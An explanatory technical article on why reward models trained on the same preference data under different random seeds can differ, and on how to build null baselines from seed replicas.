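# Random-seed variance and underspecification among reward models trained on identical data

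## Reward models, random seeds and the null baseline

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers train reward models on records of human choices between responses, then use the scores in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to rate millions of texts. The training program shuffles the data and sets some of the model's initial weights at random, and a number called the random seed determines the results of both steps. Reward models trained with the same data, starting model and settings but different seeds will therefore differ. Two such models may do equally well on the usual test and still rank the same two responses differently. Anyone who compares reward models therefore has to ask how much of the difference comes from the seed.

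### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that an annotator, human or AI, preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The annotator picks a response that names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones, over one that attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

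Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model that is already pretrained and often instruction-tuned. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the base model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and an output layer uses that list to predict the next token. Developers replace the output layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score. *CRISP* (2026) builds reward models this way from the small open models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) does so from the far larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Another kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique of the response before giving a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains both kinds and calls the scalar kind conventional. Without a qualifier, "reward model" normally means the scalar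 kind.

A new head produces arbitrary numbers until training ties them to the labels. The tie is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge picks item A over item B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Neural networks produce numbers that can be negative, so Lambert's derivation writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

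P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of zero means even odds, and a large positive margin means near certainty that the annotator will choose A. The Bradley-Terry loss for a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

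Suppose that a half-trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.8 and the vague answer 0.6. The margin is 1.2, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the annotator had chosen the vague answer, the loss would have been 1.46. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss, and each pair's influence on the margin is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.23 here and would have been 0.77 if the annotator had chosen the vague answer, so pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so a model that had learned nothing and scored every response alike would have that loss on every pair. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, because the formula uses only the margin, and this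 complicates any comparison of raw scores across models.

Held-out accuracy is the share of preference pairs, set aside before training, for which the trained reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. It depends only on the sign of each margin, not its size. The held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, with the same prompt sources, response-writing language models and annotators. Held-out accuracy therefore estimates how often the reward model would match the annotators on more pairs of the same kind.

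Most uses of a reward model apply it to other kinds of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Both procedures search for high scores, so they tend to find responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call this a "semi-adversarial dynamic" between the policy and the reward model.

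Researchers also study reward models to learn what values preference training instils. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for a model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by much the same group, compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma and attributes differences in their values to the base model. Judging that attribution requires knowing how much reward models built on the same base differ, because they would not score every answer identically either.

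### What a seed controls

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. The fine-tuning seed governs reward-model training. It determines the starting weights of the scalar head, which are drawn at random because the base model has no such head. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed reproduction of an early OpenAI project on summarisation, draws these weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of values in the hidden state.

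The number of weights that start at random depends on the recipe. A linear head on a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has 2,048 weights and possibly a constant. *OR Else* instead puts a small two-layer network with about a million weights on a hidden state of that size. It freezes the base model, so every trainable weight starts at a random value. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the head together with a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the layers of the base model. In standard LoRA, half of those matrices start at random values and the rest start at zero.

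The seed also fixes the order of the data. Training updates the weights after each batch of preference pairs, so the order determines which pairs share an update and which come early or late. The N+ reproduction makes one pass over 92,858 pairs in batches of 64, which is about 1,450 updates. *CRISP* makes two passes over its data in batches of 32.

Some recipes use dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and the seed determines which units are switched off. *OR Else* applies dropout to a tenth of the units in its head. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, turns dropout off for reward models, as does the N+ reproduction. The seed therefore affects more of the training process in some recipes than in others, so "we varied the seed" can describe different experiments. If the training script also uses the seed to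 choose which pairs to hold out, changing the seed changes the training data too, and the resulting models no longer isolate the effect of chance in training.

The fine-tuning seed does not affect the base model, which has already been trained. A separate pretraining seed determined the base model's starting weights and often the selection or order of its training text. Few people who train reward models can vary the pretraining seed, because that means pretraining a language model from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues did so with small models, pretraining five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes and then training five reward models from each copy.

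### Underspecification and multiplicity

Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when the data leaves such choices open. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. For a reward model, the pipeline consists of the base model, the preference pairs, the loss, the training settings and the check on held-out pairs. If it is underspecified, a developer cannot tell from good held-out accuracy which of many possible reward models it has produced.

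The definition covers which predictors the pipeline can return, but not how differently they behave on other data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe underspecification as reliable performance on held-out data from the training distribution but variable performance on other data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from the more familiar problem of a structural mismatch between the training data and the data in use. If annotators favoured long answers but the eventual users want short ones, there is a mismatch, and every reward model trained on those labels will tend to overrate length, whatever its seed. If the long answers in the training pairs were also nearly always the more accurate ones, a model that rewards length and a model that rewards accuracy would fit the labels about equally well, and the seed may determine which one training produces. This second case is underspecification,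 and it can be seen only on prompts where the longer answer isn't the more accurate one.

Related research starts from the same observation and looks at individual cases. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can reach nearly the same error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The models that meet a given standard of performance form a Rashomon set, and the survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) uses "multiplicity" for differences in behaviour within such a set. The survey classes the random seed as an arbitrary choice because nobody can tell how a particular seed will affect a model before training it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) had already defined a narrower term, predictive multiplicity, in which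 competing models give conflicting predictions for the same case. For reward models, this means that two equally accurate models order the same preference pair in opposite ways.

Two models with similar accuracy can disagree on many cases. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, compare a classifier that is right on 90% of cases with one that is right on 91%. If the better one fixes a few of the other's mistakes and makes no new ones, the two differ on 1% of cases. If they never err on the same case, they differ on 19%. The maximum possible disagreement grows as accuracy falls. Two reward models that each match the annotators on 70% of pairs could order anything from none to 60% of those pairs in opposite ways, and their accuracy doesn't determine where in that range they lie. Because this disagreement can occur on the held-out pairs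 themselves, multiplicity includes disagreement on familiar data, while work on underspecification concentrates on behaviour away from it. Training one reward model under several seeds follows a practical method that Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe for sampling a Rashomon set, which is to run a randomised training procedure many times and keep the models that perform well enough.

### Replicas, seed spread and the null baseline

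Reward models that share the same data and recipe but have different random seeds are replicas. The seed spread of a quantity is how much it varies across replicas. Any quantity computed from a reward model has a seed spread, including its held-out accuracy, its score for the word "freedom", and the share of prompts on which it scores a refusal above an answer. The null baseline is the difference to expect between two models that differ only by chance in training. It serves the same purpose as an A/A test in online experiments, where a company shows the same web page to two groups of visitors to measure how much their results differ by chance.

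A difference between models X and Y counts as an effect of their data or base model only if it is larger than the difference expected between two replicas of X. X and Y also have different seeds, or at least different random draws, and these could explain any gap between them. Comparing replicas measures how large a gap this randomness can produce alone.

Suppose a team trains reward model X on base model P and reward model Y on base model Q, with the same preference pairs and settings. Both reach 71% held-out accuracy. The team then takes 200 new prompts, each with a cautious and a blunt response, and finds that X scores the cautious response higher on 62% of them and Y on 54%. To test whether the seed could explain this gap, the team trains X four more times with new seeds and gets 55%, 59%, 66% and 57%. The five replicas of X differ only in seed, yet two of the ten pairs they form differ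 by more than eight points. The eight-point gap between X and Y is therefore weak evidence that base model P makes reward models more cautious. If the new replicas had instead scored 61%, 62%, 63% and 61%, no two of the five would differ by more than two points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to X's seed.

Even then the team would have only one model built on Q, and Y's figure might be unusual among its own replicas. A sound comparison needs several replicas built on each base model and a statistical test suited to their number. The baseline also applies only to one quantity on one set of prompts. The replicas of X could differ by no more than half a point on held-out accuracy and still vary by eleven points on caution, so a small seed spread in accuracy would not support the claim about base models. A gap that falls inside the null baseline does not rule out a real difference. Base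 model P may produce slightly more cautious reward models on average, perhaps by three points, but a comparison of one X with one Y is too noisy to detect it.

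## Why the same preference data can produce different reward models

Training adjusts a reward model's weights only in ways that change the margins on the training pairs. Some combinations of weights have no effect on those margins, so they keep their initial values, which depend on the seed. This can happen even in a model with two weights.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that the base model turns each response into two numbers, its length and its correctness, and that training changes only the head. The reward is

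r = w1 × length + w2 × correctness.

In every training pair, the preferred response leads by one unit on both features. The margin is therefore w1 + w2 on every pair, and the Bradley-Terry loss is −log sigmoid(w1 + w2). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds the same amount to both weights:

change in w1 = change in w2 = η × sigmoid(−(w1 + w2)).

The sum w1 + w2 grows at every step, while the difference w1 − w2 never changes.

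Suppose one seed starts the weights at (0.3, −0.1) and another at (−0.2, 0.1), and each model trains until its weights sum to 4. The second model needs about 1% more steps. The final weights are (2.2, 1.8) and (1.85, 2.15). Both models give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.98 on every training pair, and both would score 100% on held-out pairs of the same kind. On a new pair where response A is one unit longer and response B is one unit more correct, the margin of A over B is w1 − w2. This is +0.4 in the first model and −0.3 in the second, so the first ranks the longer response higher and the second ranks the more correct one higher.

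For a pair in which A leads by a units on length and b units on correctness (negative if it trails), the margin is

(w1 + w2)(a + b)/2 + (w1 − w2)(a − b)/2.

The first term reflects the training data and the second reflects the seed. If A is one unit longer and half a unit less correct, the first term is 1.0 in both models, while the second is 0.3 in one and about −0.2 in the other, so both models rank A higher. The seed reverses the order only where the first term is small.

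A real reward model has thousands of features, the numbers in its hidden state, but the algebra carries over. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. With the base model's weights held fixed, the change is

η × (probability given to the rejected response) × h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

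where h is the hidden state of the new response, and h⁺ and h⁻ are those of the preferred and rejected responses in the training pair. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the two-feature example, h⁺ − h⁻ is (1, 1) and the two new responses differ by (1, −1). The product is 1 − 1 = 0, so no amount of training on such pairs changes the new margin.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) shows that in linear networks, weights keep their starting values in directions along which the data never varies, however long training lasts. The paper calls these directions a frozen subspace. In an epidemiological example from D'Amour and colleagues, case counts from early in a simulated epidemic determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the duration of infection.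 Many combinations of transmission rate and duration give the same growth rate, and the starting guess for the duration determines which combination the fitting procedure returns. The fitted models match the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

### When the features almost always coincide

Two features rarely coincide in every pair of a real dataset, but they can come close. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways of judging outputs that were generated to differ in quality. In its original comparisons, the longer output is the better one 99.3% of the time, while human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time.

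In directions where the data varies only a little, training moves the weights slowly. Suppose that in 0.7% of the training pairs in the two-feature example, the preferred response was one unit shorter and one unit more correct. By the time the sum of the weights reached 4, w1 − w2 would have fallen from 0.4 to about 0.17 in the first model and from −0.3 to about −0.46 in the second, and the two models would still rank the new pair in opposite ways. With 7% of such pairs, the differences would be about −1.2 and −1.5, and both models would rank the more correct answer higher.

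More preference pairs of the same kind would help little. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which trains reward models for robot tasks, varied the number of preference queries from 200 to 2,000. Its baseline methods improved slightly and then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to extra samples reinforcing their reliance on spurious features, which correlate with quality in the data but are not part of it. One remedy is to add pairs that separate spurious features from quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses reward learning as a linear fit on differences in causal and spurious attributes, with augmented pairs mixed into the ordinary preference data. Such pairs are difficult to make, however. *JudgmentBench* rewrote outputs to reverse which was longer but could not fully separate length from quality, because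 longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change more than length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed on a fixed set of audit texts can show whether an attempt to remove a bias from a reward model succeeded or shifted the bias to a correlated feature, even if the auditor knows the true reward. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers during reinforcement learning, but the model also became more confident in its wording and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy held. The proof covers bias removal rather than differences between seeds, but the gap is the same in both cases, because reward models that look alike on one set of texts can differ on the texts a policy later writes.

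### Weight decay, small starting weights and full fine-tuning

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. In the two-feature example it shrinks w1 − w2 towards zero, so with enough training both models end with equal weights and score the new pair as a tie. The seed then no longer affects the result, but neither model gives correctness more weight than length. In a short run, the effect can be tiny. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes a millionth of each weight, so the roughly 1,450 updates of the N+ reproduction would remove about 0.15%.

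Some researchers want replicas to differ, because they use the disagreement to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, trains several small heads on one base model and penalises each head for moving away from its own random initial weights. This penalty preserves the differences between the heads' starting weights, which ordinary weight decay would shrink by pulling all heads towards zero.

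Smaller starting weights reduce the seed's contribution proportionally. With starting weights a tenth as large, the margins on the new pair would be +0.04 and −0.03. The two models would still rank the pair differently, but a much weaker learned signal would be enough to make them agree. If both weights start at exactly zero, they stay equal throughout training.

Longer training also reduces the seed's relative influence. Razin and colleagues prove that if the features stay fixed and some head can rank every training pair correctly, the head's direction converges to the same limit from any starting point. In the example, this limit gives length and correctness equal weight. Convergence is slow because the loss flattens as the margins grow. Raising the sum from 4 to 8 takes about fifty times as much training as reaching 4 did. The limiting direction gives both responses in the new pair the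 same score, so the seed still determines which one ranks higher at every finite step.

Full fine-tuning changes the features as well as the head, which can magnify the starting difference. If each feature in the example has a trainable multiplier that starts at 1, the gradient for each multiplier is proportional to that feature's weight in the head, so the feature that starts with more weight also grows faster. When the margin on the training pairs reaches 4, the margins on the new pair are about +1.5 and −1.3, compared with +0.4 and −0.3 when the features were fixed. Razin and colleagues note that the effect of updating the features in a real network depends on the architecture and is harder to interpret, but their experiments with all weights trained still matched the predictions of their fixed-feature theory.

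The order of the data matters too, because a pair's influence depends on what the model has already learned. A mislabelled pair has an influence of 0.5 if its margin is zero when the model sees it. If the model has already come to favour the other response by 4, the pair's influence is 0.98, and fewer updates remain to undo the change. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports results for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model and treats changes in its log-probabilities as rewards. After 1,000 steps, the margins under four seeds were 785, 2,219, 152 and 348, and the paper attributes this spread to sensitivity to data order. A loss that aims for a fixed margin gave margins between 4.9 and 7.1. Bradley-Terry reward models can vary much less. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), the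 average size of the margin ranged only from 1.45 to 1.57 across three seeds.

### Seeds mostly reorder close calls

The two-feature example suggests that replicas will disagree about order mainly where the learned part of the margin is small. A simple formula makes this precise. Take one pair of responses, A and B, and suppose that the margin of A over B across replicas follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The chance that a replica ranks A higher is p = Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Two independent replicas conflict if the first ranks A higher and the second B, or the reverse, so the probability of a conflict is

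p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

| m/s | Chance that a replica ranks A higher | Chance that two replicas conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.003 |

The expected flip rate on a set of pairs is the average of these probabilities. If a tenth of the pairs have m/s = 0.5 and the rest have m/s = 3, the flip rate is 4.5%, and about 95% of the flips come from that tenth. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many pairs in the test set have a small m/s.

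Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, measured m and s directly by training ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. They computed the mean and standard deviation of the margin for each pair in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations with an assistant. In one pair, both responses to a request for help with an outdoor running routine are clarifying questions. The mean margin is 0.0027 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so by the formula two replicas would conflict half the time. In another pair, one response refuses to give a singer's home address and the other supplies it. The mean is 9.16 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so a conflict is practically impossible.

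The standard deviation is more than four times as large for the second pair, even though its order is unlikely to change between seeds. When Wang and colleagues sorted all the pairs in the dataset by mean margin, the standard deviation was stable in the middle and rose at both ends. Changing the seed is therefore most likely to reverse the order of close pairs, but it can change the size of the margin most on the clearest ones. The value of s has to come from the pairs in question, because a single value for the whole dataset would be too large for some pairs and too small for others.

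### Noisy labels, divided labels and lack of data

Annotators often disagree. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among the labellers who produced training data for OpenAI's work on instruction following. All replicas train on the same labels, including the mistakes, so a wrong label does not by itself make them differ. In the HH-RLHF data, the ten models' mean margin contradicted the label on about a quarter of the training pairs. For one pair, about how to study for a test, the mean was −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the replicas rejected the label almost unanimously.

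Label noise increases the seed spread indirectly. Contradictory labels on similar pairs pull the margin towards zero, which creates close calls. Noise also makes it harder to learn which features matter. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that noisy preferences and irrelevant features both made learned rewards more likely to track the wrong thing. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume that annotators make more errors when two responses are closer in true quality. If so, the labels are least reliable on the pairs where replicas are already most likely to conflict. This fits the measurements by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 54% of validation pairs with a mean margin near zero, compared with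 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness in the process that generates the data. In preference data, aleatoric uncertainty includes real differences between people. If 70% of people prefer response A, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and if people split evenly, it is zero.

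More data of the right kind brings m closer to this best value and makes s smaller. On the 70:30 pair, the replicas would eventually agree on the majority's choice. On the evenly split pair, m would approach zero, so any remaining randomness could still make two replicas rank the responses differently, even though each replica would score them almost equally. A flip can therefore mean that the data contains too little information about a pair or that people are divided over it. The size of the margins helps to distinguish these cases. Replicas with large margins in opposite directions have learned different rules, whereas replicas with margins of 0.01 and −0.01 score the pair in nearly the same way.

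The data also has to separate the features that the reward model could rely on. *RewardUQ* includes a formula for estimating the uncertainty of a linear head, which can be applied to the two-feature example. With 1,000 training pairs and a regularisation strength of 1, the standard deviation of the margin is about 0.03 for a pair like those in training and 1.4 for the pair in which length and correctness conflict. Doubling the number of training pairs with more of the same kind would reduce the first figure but leave the second unchanged.

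Reward models can learn clear margins even on pairs that divide annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, and more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as preferred length, level of complexity or how to read an unclear prompt. The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority labels. In the first dataset, the model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.80 on divided pairs and 0.79 on pairs with high agreement. A majority label doesn't record how divided the annotators were, so the model learns a clear margin, and replicas may agree on a pair that divides people.

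Training on the actual proportions of votes preserves the split, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express it only by shrinking the margin between the two responses' rewards. A small margin could then mean either that everyone finds the responses about equally good or that people hold strong, opposing views. Having the reward model output a variance as well as a mean is not enough to distinguish these cases. Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise preferences alone cannot determine both, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They resolve the ambiguity by adding labels that record whether each response exceeds two fixed levels of quality.

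### Why a shared base model makes replicas alike

In the two-feature example, both models received the same measurements of length and correctness, and the seed changed only the weights on them. Replicas built on one base model also start with the same features, and these largely determine how training on one response affects the score of another. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. Across four base models and three seeds, scalar reward models ranked the paraphrases perfectly. The base models already represented responses with similar meanings in similar ways, so each new head generalised correctly.

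Shared features can also lead every replica to the same mistake. If the base model represents length on a scale twice as large as in the original example, each training step raises the effective weight on length four times as fast as the weight on correctness. When the training margin reaches 4, the two starting points give margins of +2.8 and +2.1 on the new pair, so both models rank the longer answer higher. The preference data still fits either rule, but the larger length scale leads both models to prefer the longer answer despite their different seeds.

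A controlled experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) may show this effect. The task was to pick the odd one out among five foods. In each training set, four items came from one category, such as fruit, and the fifth came from another, so "pick the one that isn't a fruit" worked as well as the intended rule. On other categories, the accuracy of ordinary reward models, averaged over three seeds, was often close to the 20% expected from guessing. The paper's likely explanation is that the models had learned the shortcut. Where the average was that low, probably none of the three models had learned the intended rule.

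Retraining the whole network does not necessarily make reward models diverse. Gleave and Irving gave each reward model a new random head, a different random half of the training pairs and full fine-tuning, but disagreement among the models still correlated only weakly with their errors (a rank correlation of at most 0.36). They suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a similar problem with LoRA adapters and suggests that they stay alike because each learns only an update to the same weights. Neither study varied the base model to test its explanation, but Eisenstein and colleagues did vary it and found that reward models built on copies of T5 with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than those that shared a copy.

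## Deciding which sources of randomness to vary

A team training replicas has to decide how much of the training process to randomize. It can rerun the same seed, change only the data order, change only the initial weights, change both, or pretrain the base model again. Each choice gives a different seed spread and therefore a different null baseline. The right choice depends on the claim being tested.

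| What changes between runs | What stays fixed | Cost of each extra run | Claim for which the spread is the null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except rounding in the hardware | Seed, data, base model, settings | One reward-model training run | New hardware or a new software version changed this model |
| Data order | Initial weights, data, base model, settings | One reward-model training run | A chosen order, such as easy pairs first, differs from a random order |
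| Initial weights of the head and adapters | Data order, data, base model, settings | One reward-model training run | A new way of setting the initial weights changes the result |
| Initial weights and data order | Data, base model, settings | One reward-model training run | Two preference datasets, recipes or base checkpoints give different reward models |
| Pretraining seed, initial weights and data order | Architecture, pretraining corpus, preference data, settings | One pretraining run and at least one reward-model training run | Two architectures or pretraining corpora give different reward models |

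Every option except a new pretraining run takes the same compute. A team training five reward models therefore gains nothing by holding the data order or the initial weights fixed, unless its claim is about one of them. Many training scripts use a single seed for everything, so separating the sources requires separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and any dropout.

### Running the same seed again

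Two runs with the same seed, data and code can still produce different models. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a graphics processor may use a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a 0.003% difference in the output of one such operation. Removing this effect requires routines that always add in the same order, because no seed controls it. These routines made the library in that study about 15% slower.

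Differences this small can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier from scratch 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. When only the rounding varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, and two runs disagreed on 10.5% of the test images on average. When everything varied, the figures were 0.26 points and 10.7%. They then made the rounding repeatable too and changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. With that change alone, the standard deviation was 0.21 points and the average disagreement was 10.6%. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies were ten points apart after three passes through the data but finished within about 0.1 points of each other.

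If reward models behaved like this, scores from five runs with the same seed would vary almost as much as scores from five runs with different seeds. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a study of how to choose which response pairs to label. They trained reward models with LoRA adapters on an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and scored them on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark with six categories. Five runs used different seeds, and five used seed 42. The table gives the gains over the base model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

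| Category | Five seeds: mean gain | Five seeds: standard deviation | Seed 42 five times: mean gain | Seed 42 five times: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.344 | 0.019 | 0.363 | 0.005 |
| Focus | 0.495 | 0.029 | 0.444 | 0.006 |
| Math | 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.145 | 0.007 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.095 | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.007 |
| Safety | 0.453 | 0.036 | 0.546 | 0.006 |
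| Ties | 0.253 | 0.072 | 0.252 | 0.008 |
| Mean score | 0.298 | 0.011 | 0.292 | 0.004 |

On the mean score, the standard deviation across different seeds was almost three times as large as across repeated runs with the same seed. It was six times as large on Safety and nine times as large on Ties. Rounding therefore accounts for about 13% of the variance across seeds in the mean score and about 1% in Ties. The Ties category tests how a model handles answers of similar quality, so its wide spread fits the expectation that changing the seed mostly reorders answers with close scores. The mean score varies less than any single category because gains in one partly cancel losses in another. A null baseline of 0.011 for the mean would therefore be far too narrow for a claim about Safety.

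Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't make it representative. On Focus, the runs with seed 42 varied by only about 0.006, yet their average was 0.051 below the average across seeds. A team that always used seed 42 would see nearly the same Focus score every time, with no sign that other seeds usually score higher.

The gap on Safety is larger still. Seed 42 averaged 0.546, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean across seeds. That is farther than any value in a sample of five can be from the sample mean. If one value is a distance d above the mean, the other four must average d/4 below it. The standard deviation is smallest, at 0.56d, when those four are equal, so d can be at most 1.79 standard deviations. Either seed 42 was not one of the five seeds, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

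A misprint could also explain the gap. The six category gains for seed 42 average 0.313, but the printed mean is 0.292. If the error is in the Safety figure, a gain of 0.420 would match the printed mean, and that is only 0.9 standard deviations below the average across seeds. The Safety gap is therefore weak evidence, but the point about repeatability doesn't depend on it.

Rounding matters more in some set-ups than in others. Melikidze and colleagues ran the same pair of tests on direct preference optimisation, again with LoRA adapters on the same base model. The standard deviation of the average score over four benchmarks was 0.003 across seeds and 0.004 across repeats of seed 42, so repeating a seed gave about as much spread as changing it. These benchmarks mostly score text that the model generates, and one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. A reward model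 generates no text, so its benchmark scores do not have this source of noise.

### Why short adapter training may be less chaotic

The image classifiers started from random weights, but a reward model starts from a pretrained network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how much this matters. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both versions to the end with the same data order and rounding. They then measured the barrier between the two results, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one set of final weights to the other. A barrier near zero means both runs ended in the same low-loss region.

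In an image classifier with random initial weights, changing a single weight at the start of training created a barrier. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones.

Reward models that share a pretrained base also seem to end up in the same region. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, trained several reward models to rank summaries and averaged their weights. On 92,000 comparisons of summaries unlike those in training, interpolating between the weights of two reward models gave a model at least as accurate as the weighted average of their accuracies. Averaging generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch. Reward models in the same region can still score individual responses differently. Kwok and colleagues found that networks can have different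 internal representations even when the barrier between them is zero.

Short training also leaves less time for a small difference to grow. Melikidze and colleagues trained their reward models for two passes over roughly 61,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 950 updates, while Summers and Dinneen trained their image classifiers for nearly 49,000. LoRA limits the change further because half of its matrices start at zero, so the adapted network initially computes exactly what the base model does.

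In the simplest case, a linear head on a frozen base model, rounding should hardly matter. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in a linear classifier by the smallest possible amount, none of its test predictions changed. The instability returned when they added one hidden layer. But a linear head can still depend heavily on its seed, as in the two-feature example. Changing the seed alters the initial weights by far more than a rounding error does, and the effect can last even if training is not chaotic.

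This stability may not be reliable. Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. On two of five language tasks, the fully pretrained version of BERT, a small language model from Google, had larger barriers than versions from earlier in its pretraining. OLMo, an open language model, showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The Adam optimiser and weight decay, both common in reward-model recipes, also made the image classifiers less stable. None of these experiments involved a reward model, so the repeated runs of seed 42 are more direct evidence. A team can check its own recipe in the same way by training one seed two or three times.

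### Data order and initial weights

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of initial weights and data order by fine-tuning BERT-large 2,100 times across four classification tasks. Only the new output layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, started from random values. On each of the three smaller tasks, they trained one model for each of the 625 combinations of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders.

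Both sources mattered about equally. In RTE, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, and there are about 2,500 training examples. Accuracy on RTE had a standard deviation of 0.069 when both sources varied, and 0.066 or 0.067 when only one did. If the two had acted separately and equally, fixing one would have halved the variance and reduced the standard deviation to about 0.049.

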